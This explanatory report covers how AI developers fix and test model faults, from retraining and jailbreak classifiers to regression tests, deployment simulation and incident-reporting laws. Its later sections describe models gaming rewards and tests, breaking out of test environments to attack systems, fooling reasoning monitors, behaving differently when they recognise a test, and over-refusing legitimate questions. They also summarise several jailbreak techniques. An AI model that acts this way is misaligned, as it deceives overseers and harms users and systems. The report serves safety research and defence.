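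A prompt edit can also reduce the pressure on a company to find the cause. Once users stop complaining, engineers move on to other work, and the temporary instruction becomes permanent. OpenAI avoided this with the goblins by also correcting the training that caused them, so later models should need the instruction less. Claude's instruction on mania and psychosis was still in the Opus 4.7 prompt in November 2026, at least 15 months after it first appeared. Anthropic may keep it as a precaution for a model that already behaves well, or the model may still depend on it. Anthropic could find out by running the model without the instruction, as businesses already do when they use the API without a similar line.

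## Correcting behaviour through training and classifiers

Retraining changes the model's weights, so the correction applies wherever the new version runs, regardless of the system prompt. Retraining usually takes weeks, so a company may update a classifier to block the worst outputs in the meantime.

### From an incident to training data

Before the company behind the invented chatbot that encourages dangerous fasts can retrain it, staff have to agree on what it should have replied. Refusing to discuss fasting at all would fail people who fast for Ramadan or before surgery. If someone feels faint on the ninth day of a fast, a better reply would tell them to stop, explain the danger and suggest medical help. Doctors can judge whether that advice is sound, but policy staff have to decide how hard the chatbot should try to dissuade an adult who wants to continue.

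Developers then check whether the behaviour specification already covers the case. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had amended its Model Spec to say that ChatGPT should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress, and should watch more closely for indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI said it was making existing goals explicit. Adding a rule does not always help. Sycophancy was already against the Model Spec when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, so another rule against it would have changed little.

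Next, doctors and staff write examples that apply the rule. Each example pairs a conversation with either an ideal reply or several replies that doctors have graded. They also need to include harmless questions, such as how long to fast before a blood test, or the model may learn to treat every mention of fasting as an emergency. If two doctors each spend six minutes on each of 500 replies, grading takes 100 hours of their time. If they agree on 75% of the replies, a third doctor has to settle the other 125.

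A language model can then write variants of each example, changing the wording, the language, the length of the conversation and the reason for the fast. Staff check a sample, because the model can accidentally make a dangerous question harmless while keeping the old label.

Engineers can use the ideal replies directly for supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they use the graded replies to train a reward model, which predicts how a doctor would score a new reply. They then have to decide how much weight to give this score relative to the other reward signals, because the chatbot will hardly change if the weight is too low and may lecture people who skip breakfast if it is too high. The teams responsible for the other signals need to be involved, since OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o incident was that a new signal had helped to weaken an older one.

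Developers do not publish what each step costs or who has to approve it. The table gives rough cost estimates for the invented fault and a plausible approver for each step.

| Step | Main cost | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the right response | A few days of discussion | Policy staff and doctors |
| Amend the behaviour specification | Days or weeks, mostly spent checking for conflicts with other rules | Policy, legal and model behaviour staff |
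| Write and label examples | 100 hours or more of doctors' time | The doctors, and someone who settles their disagreements |
| Generate variants | A little computing, and a day or two of checking | The team that maintains the training data |
| Update the reward model or training data | Several days of engineering and small trial runs | The owners of the other reward signals |
| Retrain | Days or weeks of computing, which other projects also want | The head of model training |
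| Release | A week or more of tests and gradual release | Safety and product managers |

Staff also have to add the examples to any other model already in training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit, so it needed a prompt instruction as well.

### OpenAI's changes for distressed users

OpenAI took similar steps when it changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It defined the kinds of harm, measured them, asked outside experts to review its definitions, retrained the model and measured again. OpenAI released the update on 3 October 2025, seven weeks after the version of GPT-5 it used for comparison, though some of the preparation probably began before that version came out.

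OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with this work by writing ideal responses, rating the safety of models' answers or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to compare the new model with older ones.

OpenAI measured the results in three ways.

| Area | Fall in substandard responses in real use | Fall in undesired responses, graded by clinicians | Automated test score, before and after |
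|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The columns are hard to compare because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. Still, the automated test probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score low. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to judge its answers, and a model can learn to satisfy a guide without becoming equally good at helping people.

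The clinicians' grades are a better check on whether the answers were good, although clinicians also helped shape the training. A 52% fall still leaves nearly half of the undesired responses. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair". Some agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on how often clinicians approved of the responses. Two graders who each approved 80% of responses at random would agree 68% of the time, while two who each approved half would agree 50% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels learns from judgments that another qualified person would often dispute. OpenAI can ask more clinicians to grade each response, but it still has to choose whose view prevails when they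 disagree on principle, for example about how firmly to contradict a delusion.

Retraining can also change behaviour unintentionally. In the addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported better scores in most categories of prohibited content, but the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On a test of about 4,000 factual questions, the share of hallucinated answers rose from 49% to 52%. The drop in the extremism score is small enough to be noise. The rise in hallucinations is probably too large to be chance, although it matters less than a big improvement in how ChatGPT responds to someone who may be psychotic.

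Later outside tests had mixed results. In Transluce's simulations, newer models from several developers responded much better to people in obvious crisis. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts that its staff tried before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed and some got worse with the new version. The institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. It did not repeat OpenAI's 2025 measurements, so its results do not show whether those gains lasted.

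### Choosing between nuance and a fixed limit

Anthropic works with ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support, to decide how Claude should respond to people who mention self-harm or their mental health. Anthropic passes what it learns to its training team. Anthropic wants Claude to discuss these subjects with care, without refusing or misreading what the person intends. That is a sensible aim, because someone who mentions suicidal thoughts and gets a refusal may not seek help again. But Anthropic's description of the partnership includes no before-and-after measurements, so outsiders know less about its effect than about the effect of OpenAI's changes.

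OpenAI has taken a similar approach to questions about violence. In April 2026 it said it trains ChatGPT to allow neutral questions asked for historical, educational or preventive reasons, but to leave out instructions that could help someone carry out an attack. The model therefore has to infer the purpose of a question, which users can disguise, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker reportedly did by adding the word "hypothetically". Tangermann's *Even After Two Massacres, OpenAI Still Hasn’t Stopped ChatGPT From Helping Plan* describes a Mother Jones investigation which found that it was still easy to get advice from ChatGPT on planning mass shootings.

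On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced limits that depend less on judging the user. ChatGPT will say less about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even if other websites publish the same facts. It will no longer reconstruct how an attack happened, including which weapons were chosen and where they came from, or compare in detail how much damage different attacks did. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, or how to spot warning signs. Teenagers face a further limit on practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question looks harmless, according to *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

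A limit that applies regardless of the user's reasons is harder to get around by lying about them. It also blocks people with good reasons, such as a historian who wants to compare attacks or a school official who wants to know how an attacker got past a locked door. OpenAI presumably thinks these people can find the information elsewhere. Attackers can too, but the limit at least stops the chatbot from gathering scattered details into one account for them and answering their follow-up questions. The announcement included no estimate of how many legitimate questions the new limits would affect.

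### The faster route through classifiers

Seven weeks is too long to wait when people are already sharing a working jailbreak. A company can retrain a small classifier much faster than its main model, without changing the main model's other answers.

In 2024 Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well this could work after a company had seen only a few examples of an attack. They used six kinds of jailbreak. One hid the harmful request in a code, and another led the model towards a forbidden subject over several messages. For each kind, their best method worked as follows:

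1. Take one successful jailbreak.
2. Ask a language model to summarise how it works, then to write similar prompts that ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts for each kind of jailbreak and called this step "jailbreak proliferation".
3. Train a classifier on the original jailbreak, the new prompts and a collection of harmless questions.
4. Set the classifier's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless questions as before.

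The classifier checks each prompt before it reaches the main model and blocks those it recognises as attacks. Averaged over three models, including GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. Peng and colleagues also tested it on variants it had not seen, and success rates fell by 93.6%. For example, they trained it on requests in simple codes such as the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and then tested it on requests in Morse code. They did not test it on wholly new kinds of jailbreak, so these figures don't measure how well it would block them.

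Adding all the extra prompts cut the share of attacks that the trained classifier let through from about 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over the seen and unseen variants. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns for a filter to block. This worked well on attacks that resembled the original example but much less well on the variants, as Microsoft's warning about lists of blocked words would suggest.

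Peng and colleagues point out that their approach relies on noticing an attack soon after it succeeds. It suits harms that build up over many conversations, such as a spam campaign, because the company can step in before most of the damage is done. It would work poorly as the only defence against an attacker who needs just one answer about a biological weapon. They also found that refusals of harmless questions barely rose, but the increase may be a little larger in practice because they took the harmless questions for training and testing from the same collection.

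Attackers also learned to hide requests from classifiers that read the question and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes prompts that split a harmful question into fragments scattered through computer code. Other prompts asked the model to answer in riddles, so that the answer looked innocent without the question. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the question. People paid to attack the new system found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as in the old one. They found only two, compared with 13 in the old system, which they had attacked more often, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

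The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the old system. Anthropic then added the first-stage probe described earlier and cut the computing power needed more than 40-fold compared with the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic tested the combined system on real traffic without letting it block anything, which reveals false alarms before they affect users. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system without finding a single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

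### Classifiers that read a written policy

Both of those methods need a new round of training whenever the rules change. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download, the developer edits a written policy instead. The model is given this policy together with the content to check, and it reasons about whether the content breaks the policy.

This could save days after an incident. The company with the fasting chatbot could write a paragraph on dangerous fasts one morning and test it on saved conversations that afternoon. Checking older conversations against the same paragraph might also show how long the problem had existed. The drawback is probably the extra computing, since a model that reads a policy and reasons about every message needs more than a small classifier trained for one task.

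OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) notes that even experienced teams struggle to write policies that turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which can result in gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering. A rule against "encouraging dangerous fasts", for instance, leaves open whether a 24-hour fast is dangerous and whether describing a religious fast counts as encouragement. OpenAI released six ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, including one on harmful body ideals and behaviours and one on dangerous activities and challenges. Common Sense Media and everyone.ai helped to develop them. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and acknowledges that they do not include everything in its internal rules.

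Any classifier is limited by what the product does after a flag. The product can block the reply, but someone who feels faint after nine days without food needs a good answer. The company can instead use the flag to trigger extra instructions or pass the conversation to a better model. But if no available model gives good advice, only training will help. Classifiers work better for jailbreaks, where a refusal is usually the right response.

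### Faults inside the training process

Retraining works only if the training rewards the right behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model practice tasks, called environments, that are scored automatically. If a programming task gives full marks whenever the tests pass, the model may learn to edit the tests. Earning a high score without doing the task properly is called reward hacking.

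Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes such faults in detail. In February 2026 staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from training environments that did mention one. The model had also learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic went back to a version saved three days earlier, before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments before resuming training.

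By spring, Anthropic was adding environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally scored the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. In April the company stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems that ranged from reward hacking to tasks that did not work. Their owners had to repair them, and each environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training.

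Automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. Its reviewers already had more problems than they could deal with, which may have tempted them to dismiss doubtful flags. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags.

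To find out how much harm such faults can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted test area and attacked other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. The model had behaved far less badly before this training, which is good evidence that the environments caused the change. But Anthropic had concentrated the faulty environments, whereas ordinary training mixes them with many sound ones, so the experiment is of little use for judging the effect of a smaller proportion.

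Anthropic ran the experiment after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and suspected that flawed environments had contributed. In a later, more thorough assessment, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for one of the main faults, the model's tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. The tendency did not grow during reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that the environments directly rewarded it. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour did reduce it. A developer can therefore sometimes improve a model's behaviour without knowing what went wrong, but it then has less reason to expect the next model to be free of the fault.

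### Why corrections fail

A correction can be too narrow if the examples stay close to the wording of the original report. The fasting chatbot might stop praising a "two-week water fast" but still encourage someone who writes that they are on day nine of just water and feel floaty. X's block on image edits had a similar weakness, since it mostly stopped edits involving bikinis but not leotards. Work by Peng and colleagues suggests that adding variants of the examples helps, but a language model that writes them may keep to its usual phrasing. Examples written by people from different age groups and countries would cover more of what users type.

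A correction can also be too broad. In the fasting example, 4,000 people a week receive dangerous encouragement and 196,000 receive acceptable replies. If the retrained chatbot refuses 5% of the second group, 9,800 people a week lose a useful answer. The company may accept this to prevent a death, but it can only make that decision if it counts the refusals. The main measure in OpenAI's October 2025 addendum checks whether a model avoided producing prohibited content, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

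Anthropic deliberately accepted over-refusal when it released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected its biology classifiers to flag many legitimate questions, which it would block and send to a less capable model. It accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because the classifiers let it release the model to people in other fields. The biology classifiers mostly inconvenienced biologists, whereas the cyber classifier that Anthropic added in July also affected programmers, a much larger group.

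People can complain about a refusal only if they know it happened. Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that restricted its help with developing frontier language models, and users could not see when these took effect. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust, and that a hidden one could be narrower and was ready sooner. After criticism, the company made the safeguards visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hidden safeguards have a worse disadvantage, because a user who gets a poor answer may blame the model and never report the mistake.

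Training on user ratings can later undo a correction. Someone who wants encouragement to keep fasting may give a thumbs-down to a reply that tells them to stop. If the next round of training uses those ratings, the chatbot may start to praise the fasting again, much as GPT-4o became more flattering. For health and crisis conversations, developers could train on experts' grades instead of user ratings, but this can also go wrong. A model trained to get high grades from doctors may attach a warning to every sentence, just as Mythos Preview came to add too many caveats when Anthropic rewarded honesty.

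Privacy also limits what developers can learn from an incident. The conversation that revealed the fault is often the best training example, but the user may not have agreed to its use in training. OpenAI restricts its reviewers' access to users' information and requires them to work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. Permission to read a conversation to decide whether someone is in danger does not necessarily cover training on it. Training on private conversations could also expose them, because a model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data.

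Artificial conversations avoid most of these problems. Staff can describe the fault in general terms and ask clinicians or a language model to write new examples of it. Anthropic also uses broad topic clusters from Claude's traffic to guide its safeguards, and staff can use such clusters to see which subjects need examples without reading any one person's words. However, invented users tend to explain themselves clearly. Real people in distress may make jokes, change the subject or mention the most important fact in passing, and a model trained on clear examples may not recognise their distress.

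## Testing whether a correction holds

After correcting a fault, staff usually repeat the prompt that exposed it and check the new answer. If the fault appears only occasionally, a few good answers are weak evidence that the correction worked. A regression test, which staff build from a past failure and rerun on every later version of the model, gives better evidence.

### Turning an incident into a test

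A test of the correction starts with the original prompt but also needs other wordings, because users will phrase the same problem in many ways. The table shows what a test for the invented fasting chatbot might contain.

| Kind of case | Example | Acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | The saved conversation in which the chatbot praised a two-week water fast | Explains the danger and suggests medical help |
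| Paraphrase | "Nothing but water since last Monday and the room keeps spinning" | Tells the user to stop and get medical help |
| Longer conversation | Forty friendly messages about weight loss before the user mentions fainting | The same advice, however late the symptom comes up |
| Other languages | The same questions in Hindi or Arabic, checked by a fluent speaker | The same advice |
| Harmless near-copy | "Can I drink water during a 12-hour fast before a blood test?" | A direct answer without a lecture |

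If a test didn't include harmless near-copies of the harmful prompts, a model could pass by refusing to discuss fasting at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests with both harmful and harmless prompts, covering the same 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model responded safely to 94.67% of the harmful prompts and refused none of the harmless ones.

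Long conversations are harder to script because a user's next message depends on the model's last reply. Anthropic's policy experts therefore describe an invented user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model writes that user's messages. OpenAI also uses simulated users to test conversations about mental health, and grades every reply because a dangerous answer can come partway through.

Staff should test each product separately. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout the conversation in 60% of cases without a system prompt and in 94% with the Claude app's prompt. Neither figure reflects the effect of the classifiers that Anthropic runs in production.

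To test whether a new model still makes factual mistakes, OpenAI reruns conversations in which users flagged an error. It counts how often the new model repeats that error and how often it makes any error, since a model can stop making one mistake and start making another.

### Keeping some cases out of training

If the test cases are also in the training data, the model may learn the right answers to them without behaving better on others. Staff should set some cases aside before training starts. They should put all paraphrases of a question in the same set, either training or test, because a test is too easy if the model has trained on a slightly different wording. In its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

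OpenAI also built a test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved while attempting very difficult hacking exercises. The test uses similar exercises and hides a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model is not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. OpenAI had penalised cheating in other training tasks but had not trained Astra on this setup, so the result is reasonable evidence that the correction extends beyond the training examples.

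In a different test, the correction did not extend to every similar situation. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. It acted outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

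Anthropic rebuilt its own security incidents as tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Its tests now cover that situation, but Anthropic expects other gaps remain.

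### How many runs are enough

If a fault appears in 0.5% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is 0.995ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 598, so staff need that many runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

When a test finds no failures in *n* runs, staff can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A clean result from 300 runs therefore rules out only rates above 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Even at that rate, a million relevant conversations a week would produce 100 bad replies.

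To show that a correction has reduced a fault, staff have to compare two uncertain rates, *p*₁ before and *p*₂ after. A standard approximation for the number of runs of each version is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.1% therefore takes about 2,900 runs of each version. On average, the old version would fail about 15 times and the new one about three times. With 500 runs each, the averages would be 2.5 and 0.5, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

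All these figures assume independent runs, but paraphrases of one question tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose staff run 30 paraphrases of each of 100 questions, 3,000 runs in all, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.1. Dividing 3,000 by 1 + (29 × 0.1), or 3.9, gives the equivalent of about 770 independent runs. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.4%, not 0.1%. Detecting the fall from 0.5% to 0.1% would take about 11,300 runs of each version.

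Developers often underestimate the uncertainty in their evaluation results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors, a measure of uncertainty, that are 40% to 60% too small. Reaching the reported precision would take roughly three to six times as many runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard-error formulas for clustered questions and recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes some of the noise from differences in question difficulty. Writing more distinct questions helps more than adding paraphrases.

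Small tests of long conversations are especially imprecise. Anthropic reported a score of 60% for Fable 5.1, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way, which is about what a test of 50 conversations would give. Mythos 5 scored 54% with the same margin, so the test cannot show whether the newer model is better.

### From offline tests to real use

A company can look for a returning fault at four points, before and after release.

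| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness | Who is exposed to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Rare and dangerous situations | Covers only what staff thought of | Nobody |
| Replay of real conversations | Ordinary use, including unexpected faults | Misses very rare faults | Nobody |
| Staged release | Users' reactions to the actual product | Early users may be unusual | A small share of users |
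| Monitoring after release | The largest number of conversations | Finds a fault after it has reached users | Potentially everyone |

A staged release works only if each stage lasts long enough for rare faults to appear. If people hold 2,000,000 relevant conversations a day and a fault appears in 1 in 10,000, a release to 1% of those conversations produces about two bad replies a day. The choice of early users matters too. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations before ChatGPT's paying users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Staff at such organisations may be good at finding faults in office work but are unlikely to ask about two-week fasts.

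OpenAI still tests new models on conversations that earlier ones handled badly, which shows whether known weaknesses remain but not how common they are in ordinary use. In 2026 it described a complementary method called deployment simulation, which uses a representative sample of conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how it works:

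1. Software picks conversations with the current model at random, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Automated graders count known faults in the replies, and a separate audit looks for new kinds.
4. After release, the same graders check real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a category of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, deployment simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, while the tests built from difficult conversations did so in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted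 as 7 or 15.

For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It also made some large errors. It predicted that 1.7 in 100,000 replies would involve "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but the actual figure was 35.2. It predicted that replies violating OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance would fall from 12.6 in 100,000 with the previous model to 10.6, but the rate rose to 32.1. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and have since corrected the difference they think mattered most.

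The simulation also leaves out many uses of the model. The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Because the new model writes only one reply, the test can show whether it would stop encouraging someone on the ninth day of a fast, but not whether it would have discouraged them on the first.

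Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and use other systems. OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of those systems. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. That difference is probably too large to be chance.

Outsiders can try the same approach with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent private data. That is good enough for a rough check of common faults in chat. However, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors for faults involving tools and longer tasks.

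### Automated graders and human experts

People cannot read a million replies, so developers use language models to grade them. How often a grader agrees with human experts can be a misleading measure of its accuracy when failures are rare. If 0.5% of replies are bad, a grader that approves everything agrees with a perfect expert 99.5% of the time. Staff need to measure separately how many bad replies the grader catches and how many good ones it flags.

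Suppose an automated grader catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 0.2% of good ones. If the true rate of bad replies fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall from about 0.65% to 0.29%, making the correction seem much less effective than it was. In a test of 3,000 replies, experts could remove the false alarms by reading the 10 to 20 replies that the grader flagged. To estimate how many bad replies it missed, they would also need to read a sample of those it approved.

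Expert judgment is also an imperfect standard. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed with each other about replies to distressed users, so a grader's rating can differ from one clinician's without being wrong.

Graders can favour irrelevant features, such as length. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, longer replies have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length. A grader may also be too strict. Anthropic deliberately grades replies to harmful requests conservatively, and many of those it marked as failures discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

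A model's persuasive explanation can also mislead a grader. Anthropic tested new monitors on the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed it, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated.

Replacing the grader with another model can reveal some of these problems. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four developers with one OpenAI grader and then with another, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But the two graders might both score OpenAI's models too highly. OpenAI's deployment forecasts have a similar weakness, because the same graders produce the forecast and check it. If they fail to detect a kind of harm both times, the forecast will look accurate.

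### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of traditional ones. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. This strongly supports using real conversations, at least for chat.

Models seem to be recognising tests more often in some settings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on the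 tasks where neither model showed such awareness. The similar figures make test awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, though the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that recognises a test can also behave worse than it would in real use. In Anthropic's reconstruction of an incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might have been more careful in a real one. But Mythos 5 had made the same statement while attacking real systems, so Anthropic cannot dismiss the failures.

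### Deciding which results block a launch

Staff should write down the pass mark before they see the results, because people who have spent weeks on a correction will be tempted to accept a near miss. For the fasting chatbot, the company might block the launch if:

- the upper bound on the rate of dangerous replies is above 0.1%
- the new version refuses noticeably more of the harmless near-copies
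- a doctor who has read the replies raises a serious objection that nobody has resolved

Three failures in 3,000 independent runs give an observed rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.26%, and the model would fail on that upper bound. The doctor's objection is included because test results can miss a problem that nobody has tested for, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery.

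The more blocking tests a company runs, the more likely a sound model is to fail at least one by chance. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, that likelihood is 64%. Making every test more lenient would reduce false alarms but miss more real faults. Rerunning a failed test on new cases is safer, as long as staff set the rule for reruns in advance and don't keep trying until the model passes.

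Developers reveal little about the scores their models must reach to pass. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions an alignment evaluation that could block GPT-6 Astra from internal use, but does not give the passing score. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 even though, without a system prompt, it responded safely to harmful prompts about two percentage points less often than Fable 5. With the Claude app's system prompt, the two models scored almost the same, so the release was easier to justify for people who use the app than for businesses that write their own system prompts.

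A regression test should stay in use even after years of perfect scores, because a later round of training can bring the fault back. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection because recent models did so well on them that the tests no longer measured progress, but a regression test has a different purpose, which is to detect a fault that returns.

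## Reporting incidents to authorities and other developers

After a developer corrects its model, others may still need to know what went wrong. A competitor's model may have the same weakness, and a government cannot respond to a danger it doesn't know about. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting and information sharing from incident response. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, usually from a company, that a qualifying event has happened. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others that helps them prevent similar events.

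### Reporting duties in December 2026

California, the EU and China already require some developers to report incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. California's rules are in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's are in *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, described the EU's code of practice and the Chinese measures in a review of what developers disclose.

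| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Exempt from public records requests; the state produces an anonymised summary each year from 2027 |
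| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same definition | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | Exempt from public records requests; yearly summary from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
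| China, generative AI measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Unlawful content, or illegal use of the service | No fixed number of days | Officials who inspect a service must protect trade secrets and personal information |

These duties are separate from child-abuse reports and police referrals, which concern individual users.

A California report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report later. Members of the public can report through the same confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority can act on it, such as the police.

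New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion.

California and New York require every developer above the computing threshold to report, but they fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeated violations.

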